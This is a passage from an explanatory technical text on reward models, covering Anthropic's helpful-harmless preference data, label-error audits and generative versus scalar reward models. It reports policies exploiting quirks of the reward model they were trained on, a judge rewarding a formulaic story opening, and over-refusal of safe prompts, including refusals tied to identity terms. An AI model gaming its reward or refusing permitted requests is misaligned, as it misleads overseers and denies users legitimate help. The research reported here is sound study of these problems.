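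A fairer test uses pairs whose human ratings differ clearly on one quality and hardly at all on the others, which can be built from datasets that rate each quality separately. The matching head should rank these pairs correctly, and do so better than the other 18. If the safety head ranks pairs that differ only in helpfulness as well as the helpfulness head does, the model has not separated the two qualities as fully as the heads' names suggest. The backbone is one likely source of such overlap, because all 19 heads take the same hidden representation as input. If pretraining represented safe and helpful answers in similar directions, the heads' scores can rise and fall together even when their weights differ.

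## What does the Anthropic helpful-harmless dataset teach a reward model?

The dataset mainly teaches a reward model which of two similar responses a crowdworker preferred. It also teaches the model to judge responses to dangerous requests by a different standard from responses to ordinary requests. It can't teach an absolute standard of harm, because many chosen responses are harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse.

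### How Anthropic collected the comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues, describes two datasets collected separately through nearly the same chat interface. For the helpful dataset, crowdworkers could ask for help with any text-only task, and they picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. For the harmless dataset, they tried to provoke harmful responses (red teaming) and picked the more harmful of two.

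The researchers let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Most of the data came from US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and early in the project about 20 people produced about 80% of it. Anthropic selected its regular workers by how well they wrote, without checking whether their choices agreed with anyone else's. When the researchers later judged some of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

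The data came in three rounds, nearly all of it from models with 52 billion parameters.

| Round | What wrote the responses | Helpful comparisons | Harmless comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to behave as if it had a prompt full of good example conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with best-of-n sampling by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
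| Online | Policies trained by reinforcement learning, replaced about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

Helpful comparisons make up nearly three quarters of the total, and almost all of the harmless ones come from the base round.

### What "chosen" means in the harmless part

In the harmless part, workers picked the more harmful response, and the other one is labeled "chosen". Asking for the less harmful response instead would make no difference for a single comparison, but the conversation continued with the response the worker picked. Each new turn in the harmless part therefore followed the more harmful of the two previous responses, while in the helpful part it followed the more helpful one.

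Bai and colleagues chose this method because it let workers fully explore how a model could be tricked, and because some workers in early trials had found it confusing to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful response. But after the first turn, the data contain few good responses to dangerous requests. A good response might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it, which the researchers call "hostage negotiation". A reward model can't learn to rank such responses above a flat "I can't answer that" from data that almost never include them.

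The researchers saw the effect in early policies, many of which recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The policy's rewards on red-team prompts had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while its rewards on helpful prompts were still in the ordinary range. Increasing the number of helpful prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked how good the chosen responses are. They hand-labelled a random 10% (about 4,200) of the 42,000 chosen conversations in the harmless part.

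| Label | What the chosen response does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to answer, for example with nonsense, a repeated question or a claim not to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

The researchers labelled each conversation only once, so nobody knows how consistently they applied the categories. But the acceptable share is so small that moderate labelling errors wouldn't change the overall finding.

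A Bradley-Terry label can be correct even when both responses are harmful. But a pointwise classifier trained on the same data would learn to label harmful responses as good, since they make up 44% of its good examples in this part of the dataset. This is a strong reason to train on pairs with this dataset. Even so, a correct ranking of two harmful responses doesn't show how harmless a response must be before a developer should let users see it.

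The unhelpful responses cause a different problem. A worker may sensibly prefer nonsense to a racist joke, and the reward model then learns that nonsense is better than the joke. To learn that a clear refusal is better than nonsense, it needs pairs in which the refusal won. Such pairs make up at most 11.8% of the sample, because only that share of the chosen responses was acceptable.

### Two opposed standards in one score

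Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below chance on the other, meaning they preferred the wrong response more often than not. The two goals can conflict, since a detailed plan for a bank robbery is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

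*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) found a similar reversal when it compared two versions of a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, an earlier one trained on three other datasets and a later one also trained on the helpful-harmless data. OpenAI's GPT-4 marked each text for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the reward with the prompt and other features held constant. In the earlier version, harmless texts scored 0.85 lower than harmful ones. After training on the helpful-harmless data, they scored 2.09 higher, and the bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

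Reward models trained on both parts learned both standards. This is consistent with the earlier result that anything two responses share, including the prompt, cancels out of the score gap, because the prompt can still change how much a feature of the response raises or lowers its score.

One number per response is enough to express both helpfulness and harmlessness, provided the backbone can distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. Suppose one entry of the hidden representation is 1 if the response does what the user asked, another is 1 if it does something dangerous that the user asked for, and both are otherwise 0. If their weights are 2 and −5, a response that gives a requested recipe scores 2 points above a refusal. A response that helps plan a bank robbery, as requested, scores 2 − 5 = −3, or 3 points below a refusal.

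Bai and colleagues suggest that the mixed reward models may, roughly, first classify the data and then choose a score accordingly. Such a model would contain a classifier of requests rather than responses. In a separate experiment, they measured how far the hidden representation of each new prompt was from those of typical helpful prompts. With the best layer of the largest model, a random red-team prompt was farther away than a random helpful prompt about 85% of the time. A linear classifier also trained on ten red-team prompts scored the red-team prompt higher 94% of the time. Language models therefore already represent much of the difference between the two kinds of request.

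The conflict also had less effect on larger reward models. Giving the harmless comparisons ten times as much weight in the loss lowered accuracy on the helpful part by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

However, crude cues can also determine which standard a model applies. Chehbouni and colleagues found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpful part. They trained three older language models with DPO and counted refusals on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts.

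After training on the helpful part alone, the policies refused less than 2% of safe prompts and less than 2% of unsafe ones. After training on the whole dataset, they refused 44% to 63% of unsafe prompts, but also 16% to 34% of safe ones. GPT-2 large refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American" and 20% of those containing "older". Removing every training conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such identity terms cut its refusals of safe prompts from 34% to 23%. The same change had a smaller effect on a second model and slightly increased refusals by the third.

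These figures overstate what the policies learned about safety. The researchers detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in confused responses, and many of the chosen responses are confused. The policies were also trained to imitate the chosen responses before DPO, so some of the apologies may come from imitation rather than from the comparisons.

### How accurate are reward models trained on these data?

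Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, going through the data once. For the helpful part, pairwise accuracy roughly followed the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If we take the logarithms to be natural ones, 80,000 comparisons give about 66% for the smallest model and 71.5% for the largest. Making the model 4,000 times larger therefore adds about 6 points. Doubling the data adds about 1 point, so if the trend continued, the largest model would need some 23 million comparisons to reach 80%.

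Accuracy also fell as the responses improved. The reward model trained on all three rounds ranked the responses correctly in 74% of held-out comparisons from the base round, 70% from the rejection-sampling round, and 67% from the online round. Two good responses tend to have similar scores, and the differences between them take more skill to judge. The data also contain fewer examples of very good responses.

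The researchers also checked calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the share of correct predictions. Reward models trained only on the helpful part were very well calibrated. Those trained on both parts were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their score gaps implied.

The researchers then tested whether the models had learned more than their workers' habits. On comparisons that Anthropic had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward models reached 86%, compared with an average of 75% that another group reported for people. The three confident mistakes all involved honesty. In one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better response, the assistant says it doesn't know. The worse response is a polished explanation that gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed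 to win. The reward models scored the polished explanation much higher. Workers who didn't check facts would probably have made similar choices, although the researchers also note that people wrote these test responses, while the training data contained only responses written by models.

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether the score can classify single responses. It uses Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a separate dataset in which each chatbot message is labeled as harmful or not. The harmful messages received clearly lower rewards as a group, and the researchers conclude that their reward models were effectively classifying them. The scores therefore carry some information about harm across different prompts, but a difference between the two groups is much weaker evidence of a classifier than a cutoff that separates them would be.

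### Two reward models from the same data

A reward model can overfit the comparisons it is trained on. To measure this, Bai and colleagues split the comparisons from the first two rounds in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies to maximize one model's reward and scored the policies' responses with the other model.

The two reward models agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the one held back. The policy had found responses that scored well because of details specific to one reward model's half of the data. Larger reward models were harder to exploit in this way.

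This test can't detect mistakes that both halves share. If workers in both halves prefer confident false answers, both reward models will score those answers highly and the scores won't diverge. Human comparisons are a stricter test, and they showed the online policies improving less than their reward model had predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because the policies were trained to write one response at the end of an existing conversation but were tested in whole conversations.

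### How many labels are wrong?

Three groups have compared the dataset's labels with language models' judgements to look for errors. The public version has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs.

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 judge each pair four times without using the original label. They kept a pair only if GPT-4 made the same choice at least three times, even if that choice contradicted the original label. They also removed pairs whose chosen response was toxic and pairs with identical or empty responses.

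On the cleaned mixed test set, the best of the ten reward models, Starling-34B, reached 80.2%, and several well-known ones did much worse. GPT-J, for example, scored 45.3% on the harmless part, below chance. Because the cleaning relies on GPT-4, the new test set favours reward models that agree with GPT-4. Starling-34B reached only 74.0% on comparisons from the online round, compared with 80.5% on helpful ones from the base round. Good responses are therefore hard to rank even after the cleaning removes the most ambiguous pairs.

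In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched for labels that conflict with those of similar pairs. They asked the language model Qwen3.5-9B which response in a pair people had preferred and recorded the probability it gave to the human choice. They then repeated the question 15 times, each time first showing the model one similar pair with its label. They flagged the pair if these examples raised or lowered the probability by an unusually large amount. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was wrong.

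In the test split, the method flagged 450 pairs, and Gemini found errors in 31.5% of them, compared with 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in total, but 31.5% of 450 is only about 142, so the total probably includes errors in some of the similar pairs used for comparison.

The researchers also gave the pairs to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. All three models reached the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs. At least two of them confirmed 118 of the errors, and all three confirmed 38. The confirmed errors make up between 0.4% and 2.2% of the test split, depending on how much agreement we require. Neither figure is an estimate of the total, because the search concentrated on about 5% of the pairs in the split. If the whole split had errors at the rate Gemini found in random pairs, it would contain nearly 1,600, but other capable models often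 disagree with Gemini's verdicts.

Trained models tend to agree with the arbitrators. Three models each disagreed with the human label on about 37% of all test pairs, on 73% to 83% of the 191 errors, and on 87% to 95% of the errors that all three arbitrators confirmed. This supports the arbitrators' verdicts, but as Song and colleagues note, language models may share preferences that people don't have.

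Reward models also fail to learn many of the labels they train on. In *SEAL*, training on the helpful-harmless data raised the OpenAssistant model's agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74%. On about 8% of pairs, the model agreed with the label before training but disagreed afterwards. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both times.

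Song and colleagues tracked a similar process in the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO. Late in training, this reward ranked 71% of clean training pairs correctly, but only 41% of those with confirmed errors. The formula for a training step shows how this can happen. A wrong label pushes the scores one way, each similar pair with a correct label pushes them the other way, and the larger group determines the overall direction.

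### How much do wrong labels limit accuracy?

If annotators prefer one response in a pair 73% of the time, even a perfect reward model will match a random annotator's label only 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers 63% of the time, which gives a rough idea of this limit. If both groups erred independently at the same rate (the assumption used earlier for Ouyang and colleagues' contractors), about a quarter of the labels would be wrong, and a perfect reward model would match about 75% of them.

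That is close to the 74% that Bai and colleagues report for the base round, but the calculation is too rough to show that their model had reached the limit. It uses about 320 pairs, on which the reward model was several points less accurate than usual. The researchers may also have had different standards from the crowdworkers. If so, a reward model that learned the crowdworkers' standards could predict their labels with more than 75% accuracy.

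Correcting the confirmed label errors changes accuracy little. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on about 160,000 uncleaned pairs, and its implicit reward ranked 68.5% of the original test pairs correctly. Accuracy rose to 69.2% with corrected test labels, and to 69.8% when the training labels were corrected too. On the 142 test pairs with reversed labels, the best cleaned version ranked only five more pairs correctly, a gain of 3.5 points. Each figure comes from one full training run, although a follow-up with five shorter runs per version found a similar gain. Most of the remaining mistakes must come from close calls, errors the audit didn't find, and weaknesses in the model.

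Random errors also do less damage than you might expect from how many there are. If annotators prefer A to B 95% of the time and we reverse 10% of the labels at random, A still wins about 86% of the comparisons. The reward gap learned through Bradley-Terry training shrinks from about 3 to 1.8, but A still ranks above B, and more data makes that order more certain.

Mistakes that most workers share are more serious, because collecting more data reinforces them. If most workers prefer a fluent false answer to an honest "I don't know", the reward model learns to score the false answer higher. It will still agree with most held-out labels from the same workers. An audit that searches for labels that conflict with those on similar examples is likely to miss these mistakes, because the labels are consistent with one another.

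### The case for the dataset

Bai and colleagues wanted to test training methods and didn't claim to define helpful or harmless behaviour. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise should create a high-quality set of comparisons. They also criticised their own harmless data and advised others to have workers choose the response that moves the conversation in a better direction.

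Policies trained with both the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of the dataset were very helpful and much less harmful than policies trained only for helpfulness. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, repeats the finding that combined training made models significantly more harmless. Almost half of the chosen responses in the harmlessness part may be harmful, but the comparisons still contained enough information to steer a policy away from worse responses.

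Anthropic also designed the data collection to be repeated. Each new policy wrote better responses, workers compared them, and Anthropic trained a new reward model on the results. To test whether repeating the process helped, the researchers trained one policy using 44,000 helpful comparisons from the base round and another using the same number drawn evenly from all three rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

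Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers that cite the dataset and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data as a fixed benchmark for preference training or cited the work as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or a drawback of safety, and tended to present it as unavoidable. Bai and colleagues considered the tension real, but they attributed part of it to how they had collected the data and found that the tension was weaker in larger reward models.

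After the base round, Anthropic added 74,000 helpful comparisons but only 2,000 harmless ones. A reward model trained on the public data therefore learns about harm almost entirely from the responses of the project's first and weakest model.

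## Does a reward model judge better when it answers in words?

A reward model often ranks responses better when it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, especially on material unlike its training data. Answering with a single word makes less difference, because the model then computes the score in nearly the same way as it would with a scalar head. The advantage of writing out the reasoning shrinks, and sometimes reverses, when developers use the judgements to train a policy.

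### From a verdict word to a number

In the simplest kind of generative reward model, a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" follows the response, and the score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as the next word. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models this way in *Generative Verifiers*, using the ordinary next-word prediction loss on correct and incorrect solutions to reasoning problems.

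The backbone computes a hidden representation h at the last token of the question. Multiplying h by the unembedding layer's row of weights for "Yes", w(Yes), gives the logit of "Yes", which is its score before conversion to a probability. The probability is

p(Yes) = e^(w(Yes) · h) / Σᵥ e^(w(v) · h),

where the sum covers every word v in the vocabulary. The formula for "No" has the same denominator, which cancels in the log odds:

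log(p(Yes) / p(No)) = w(Yes) · h − w(No) · h = (w(Yes) − w(No)) · h.

Subtracting the "No" logit from the "Yes" logit gives the same score as a scalar head whose weights are the "Yes" row of the unembedding layer minus the "No" row. In the earlier example, a head with weights of 4 and 1 gave response A, with entries 0.8 and 0.3, a score of 3.5. If the "Yes" row is (3, 1) and the "No" row is (−1, 0), the logits are 2.7 and −0.8, which also differ by 3.5. If the model gives almost no probability to other words, the probability of "Yes" is σ(3.5), or 97%. This equivalence also fits what Razin and colleagues found, that verdict-word rewards handle paraphrases about as well as scalar heads.

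A new scalar head starts with weights that carry no information, while the output-layer rows for "Yes" and "No" already reflect how people use those words. A developer can therefore get a verdict without preference training, although it may be poor. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct which of two responses was better. Its immediate answers matched the labels on 52.3% of UltraFeedback pairs, barely better than guessing, and on 60.6% of RewardBench pairs.

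A developer can also change the standard for judging a response by rewriting the question in the prompt, because the backbone computes different hidden representations of the same response when the question is about correctness than when it is about politeness. A developer can add instructions to a scalar head's input as well, but if every training example has the same instructions, the head isn't trained to respond to new ones.

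Reward models that answer with a verdict word can be trained on different objectives. Zhang and colleagues train theirs on single solutions labeled right or wrong, which makes it a pointwise classifier. Applying the Bradley-Terry loss to the log odds of "Yes" on preference pairs instead would again leave the zero point undetermined.

### Choosing between two responses

Many generative reward models take both responses at once and answer "A" or "B". Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *GRAM* that the loss for training such a model has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. If A is the chosen response and Z(A) and Z(B) are the logits of the two letters, the loss is −log σ(Z(A) − Z(B)).

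They also use label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain. A smoothing factor ε adds ε(Z(A) − Z(B)) to the loss, which is then lowest when the predicted probability of A is 1 − ε. With their value of 0.1, the gap between the logits stops growing at about 2.2, a predicted preference of 90%, even if every annotator picks the same response.

However, the model computes both Z(A) and Z(B) from one hidden representation of the whole text, so they aren't separate scores for the two responses. The model is the pair model described earlier, with letters as its output. Any classifier with two possible answers has a loss of this form, so the shared formula doesn't make it a Bradley-Terry model.

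Getting a reward for a single response requires another response to compare it with. Wang and colleagues use a reference response written by a language model. They present the pair in both orders and average the two probabilities that the response being scored is better. Mahan and colleagues instead propose using the log odds that the response beats the reference, which under the Bradley-Terry model equal the difference between the two responses' rewards.

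The choice between the probability and its log odds affects reinforcement learning. Two responses with log odds of 3 and 5 against the reference have probabilities of 95.3% and 99.3%, so using probabilities makes differences between very good responses look small.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A generative reward model can also write an analysis of the response before giving its verdict. The probability of the verdict word still comes from one hidden representation, but that representation also depends on the analysis. The model can therefore check a solution one step at a time, whereas a scalar head is limited to what the backbone can compute in a single pass.

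Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a word problem about streaming services. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for buying both. The solution gave the total price as $8, but the correct total was $16. A verifier that returns only a number gave the solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The model that reasoned before scoring identified the missing $8 and gave the solution a probability of 0.0015.

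That score is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 analyses written by the model. The researchers averaged because the model samples its words at random, so it may catch an error in one analysis and miss it in the next. On a harder algebra problem with an arithmetic slip, the average was 0.438, about what 14 confident "Yes" verdicts out of 32 would give. The number-only verifier gave 0.827. The researchers picked both examples to show the method working.

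The final verdict can also be a grade. *Think-RM* (2025) describes two versions of a model that reasons at length before comparing two responses. One version names the better response. The other gives a nonzero whole number from −3 to 3 that shows which response is better and by how much.

Some newer reward models judge responses by written criteria. Liu and colleagues describe CE-RM, which applies a unified set of criteria to each response and improved the policies trained against it. They also describe Rubric-ARM, which jointly trains one model to write criteria and another to apply them, and EvoRubrics, which keeps updating the criteria as the policy improves. Developers can inspect written criteria more easily than thousands of weights, but they still have to check that the verdicts follow the criteria.

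### How models learn to reason about responses

Preference data contain verdicts but usually no reasoning, so developers have to get the reasoning from a language model. One method is to have the model judge each training pair, keep the analyses that end in the right verdict, and train the model to imitate them. Mahan and colleagues' model reached 67.4% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs after such training, about the same as the 67.8% the original model reached by reasoning before this training. When they used DPO to make analyses with right verdicts more likely than analyses with wrong ones, accuracy rose to 73.9%.

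*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found an even larger difference with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that compared short stories.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 60.0% |
| Imitating its own successful analyses | 60.7% |
| Imitating analyses by a 32-billion-parameter model | 64.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the verdict | 83.2% |

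The last method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that draws several outputs for each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The model wrote eight analyses of each pair and earned a reward for each one that reached the right verdict. In both experiments, the successful method also used the analyses that led to wrong verdicts. *Think-RM* combines the two approaches, first training the model to imitate long analyses and then using reinforcement learning.

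### Familiar and unfamiliar data

In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang and colleagues report that generative verifiers beat ones that output only a number, but by default they also trained the generative models to write correct solutions. When a generative verifier picked among solutions by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school math problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The starting figure seems to be what Gemini solved without a verifier, so the rise doesn't measure the advantage over a number-only verifier. The training labels marked answers as right or wrong, so the results may not carry over to preferences.

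Mahan and colleagues compared a scalar head, a verdict-word model and a reasoning model, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training on UltraFeedback, all three scored 73% to 74% on held-out pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench, the verdict-word model (78.9%) and the reasoning model (81.9%) both scored higher than the scalar head.

The differences were larger after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of math, code and logic problems. On held-out pairs, the scalar head scored about 94% and the reasoning model 90.2%. But on RewardBench's reasoning category, the scalar head fell below chance, while the verdict-word model scored 70.8% and the reasoning model 87.2%. The original Llama model, reasoning without any preference training, scored 76.6%. Training had therefore made the scalar head and the verdict-word model worse at judging unfamiliar reasoning problems than the model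 they started from.

The generative models used more computation in this comparison, because each of their scores comes from a majority vote over 32 samples. With UltraFeedback as the training data, voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, which is more than the reasoning model's lead over the verdict-word model.

*GRAM* compares scalar-head models with A/B models that answer without written reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. They tested each model on held-out pairs from that dataset, on RewardBench, and on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH).

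| Model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Scalar head with an added language-model loss | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| A/B verdict | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| A/B verdict with extra pretraining and label smoothing (GRAM) | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

The plain scalar head beat the plain A/B model by 2.5 points on familiar data but trailed it by 5.9 points on RewardBench. The pattern was the same with a 3-billion-parameter backbone. Wang and colleagues suggest that a scalar head overfits because its training signal is so direct, while an A/B model's longer and more varied input makes the task harder and forces the model to generalise. They didn't test this explanation separately.

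The A/B model also reads both responses together, so we can't tell how much of its lead comes from answering in words. Adding a language-model loss to the scalar head helps preserve the backbone's ability to write, and it closed about half of the RewardBench gap. This suggests preference training had damaged something useful in the backbone. However, the same loss lowered the smaller model's RewardBench score from 72.8% to 71.2%.

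GRAM's extra pretraining uses no preference labels. The model learns to write two responses to each prompt, one after the other, before it learns to compare them. This pretraining reduced the number of labels needed for a new task. With 3,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, GRAM reached 75.6%, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that generative reward models usually beat scalar heads on the same base model in some reasoning tasks, particularly when picking the best of several answers. They also report that language models that reason better tend to make better generative reward models, especially for math and code.

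### Using the verdict as a reward

A reward model must do more than rank pairs correctly to train a good policy. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with *GRAM*, trained scalar and generative reward models on 40,500 comparisons and found that the generative ones were much better at ranking. It then used each kind to train policies with GRPO. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the scalar head won 30.5% of AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons, and the one trained with the generative model won 31.4%. The generative model had also learned from annotators' written explanations of their choices, which the scalar head couldn't use.

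Results with 8-billion-parameter reward models were mixed. The policy in the table reasoned before answering, and higher scores are better on every benchmark.

| Reward used to train the policy | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar head | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
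| Generative, probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Generative, wins against fixed responses | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

The scalar head did better on three of the five benchmarks when the reward was the probability of the verdict. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to "probability collapse", in which the probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1 because the word "A" is almost certain to follow a written analysis that has concluded A is better. If a policy writes eight responses, and six get a reward near 1 and two get a reward near 0, GRPO makes all six more likely by about the same amount per response, even if one is excellent and another is only just better than the reference.

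Their solution, which produced the last row of the table, counts wins instead of using the probabilities. The reward model compares each response with several fixed responses from a separate reference policy, and the reward is the number it beats, so a response that beats seven of eight now gets a higher reward than one that beats five. In the table, a majority of eight votes decides each comparison.

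The improvement is large, but some of it may come from converting judgments into win counts rather than from judging in words, because the main experiments don't include a scalar head whose scores were converted the same way. Counting wins also takes a lot of computation. Comparing 16 responses with 8 fixed ones takes 128 comparisons, or 1,024 with eight votes each, and the model writes an analysis for every comparison. A scalar head scores the 16 responses in 16 passes without generating any text.

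*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains a verifier without written explanations. The verifier compares an answer with a reference answer, and its confidence in the verdict serves as the reward. The reward can therefore take intermediate values, unlike a plain right-or-wrong reward.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a much coarser reward, used to train the language model CompassMax-V3-Thinking. An 8-billion-parameter generative reward model reasons and then answers "A", "B" or "TIE". During reinforcement learning, a response gets a reward of 1 if it is at least as good as the reference answer and 0 if it is worse. If every response to a prompt beats the reference, all the rewards are equal, so comparing them gives GRPO no training signal. This is one example of developers using such a model to train a large system, and it doesn't show how common the practice is.

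### When the less accurate judge trains the better policy

Raychev and colleagues compared generative reward models that reason before answering with ones that answer "A" or "B" immediately. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare stories, then used these models to train policies. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the reward model compared them in both orders, and the researchers used DPO to train the policy on the resulting preference. They repeated this with new stories as the policy changed.

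The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the one with more votes as better, and used it as the standard throughout. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. This model supplied the labels for training the smaller reward models and later ranked the policies' stories.

The reasoning models agreed with this standard more often at every size, but the models that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The best scores of those policies were 126 Elo points higher on average, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. The confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in five of the eight settings.

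Training a reasoning model further could also make it less useful. In a separate test, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a stronger policy than a later version with 82.3%. Accuracy was measured on pairs of human-written stories, but the policy's stories become less like those as its training continues. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that a model may learn analyses that work on the training stories but become unreliable on the policy's.

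The reversal calls for caution. The standard is itself a Qwen3 model that answers without reasoning, so it may share biases with the smaller models that do the same. The researchers also trained the two groups differently, using imitation for immediate answers and GRPO for reasoning. A different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the immediate-answer policy's story in 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of that policy's best-rated stories had the same opening line, which suggests that the standard was rewarding a formula. The study also included no scalar heads, so it shows that written reasoning can fail to help a policy, but not that a scalar head would have done better.

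### Cost and sensitivity to wording

A model that immediately gives a one-word verdict uses about as much compute as a scalar head, apart from the extra words in the prompt. Written reasoning uses far more. Scoring 16 responses with 32 analyses each requires generating 512 analyses. Liu and colleagues suggest that systems with heavy traffic may do better with a cascade, in which a model that uses little compute handles most cases and passes the rest to one that uses more.

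Judging in words also introduces biases. Pan and colleagues list position bias, in which the verdict depends on the order of the responses, and self-preference bias, in which a language model favours its own writing. A scalar head that scores each response separately has no position bias, although it can still favour a familiar style.

Raychev and colleagues tried to train position bias away by giving a correct verdict an extra reward if the model was also right with the responses swapped. They later worked out that the bonus had almost no effect, because it doubled the reward of every correct analysis in a group, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0 therefore both become 1, 1, −1 and −1.

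Small changes in the responses can also affect any kind of reward model. Pan and colleagues note that minor rewording can change scores considerably. *Reward Auditor* proposes measuring how far a model's confidence falls after changes such as typos or new formatting, even if the ranking stays the same. A drop in confidence from 95% to 60% leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged but sharply reduces the difference between the two rewards. A generative model's verdict can also change when the developer rewords the question it is given.

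### Do the written reasons explain the verdict?

The usual training methods don't ensure that the reasons a reward model gives explain its verdict. Raychev and colleagues point out that GRPO rewards the final verdict without checking the steps that led to it. A model that makes two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one that reasons correctly.

Choosing training examples by their verdicts has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that many analyses with the right "Yes" or "No" were still poor, since guessing gives the right answer half the time. They got better analyses by showing the language model a reference solution as it wrote them, which made errors easier to find. They left the reference out when training the verifier.

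Mahan and colleagues gave a language model the correct verdict, had it write a justification, and trained a reward model on the result. This model did as well as their best reasoning model on pairs from the training dataset, but on RewardBench it did worse than the original Llama model with no preference training. Learning to write plausible justifications was enough to get high accuracy on familiar data, so such accuracy is weak evidence that a model's reasons are sound.

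When a reward model writes an analysis and then puts nearly all its probability on one verdict word, the verdict follows closely from the text before it. But the model may have favoured one response from the start and written an analysis to match. A developer could look for this by comparing the model's immediate verdict with its verdict after reasoning, or by replacing a key step in the analysis and checking whether the verdict changes.

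Some reasons are useful even if they didn't cause the verdict, because a person can check them without knowing anything about the model. The claim that two subscriptions cost $16 rather than $8 is an example. A claim that one story "has more depth" is much harder to check, and preference data consist largely of judgements of that kind.

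## Why can a model that ranks pairs well still be a poor reward?

Pairwise accuracy measures only whether a reward model puts two responses in the right order, and developers usually collect those responses before they train the policy. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores, and it moves the policy towards responses that no annotator has compared. A reward model can therefore rank held-out pairs well and still cause a policy to learn slowly or learn the wrong behaviour.

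### When the order is enough

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so doubling them, cubing them or replacing them with ranks doesn't change which response it picks.

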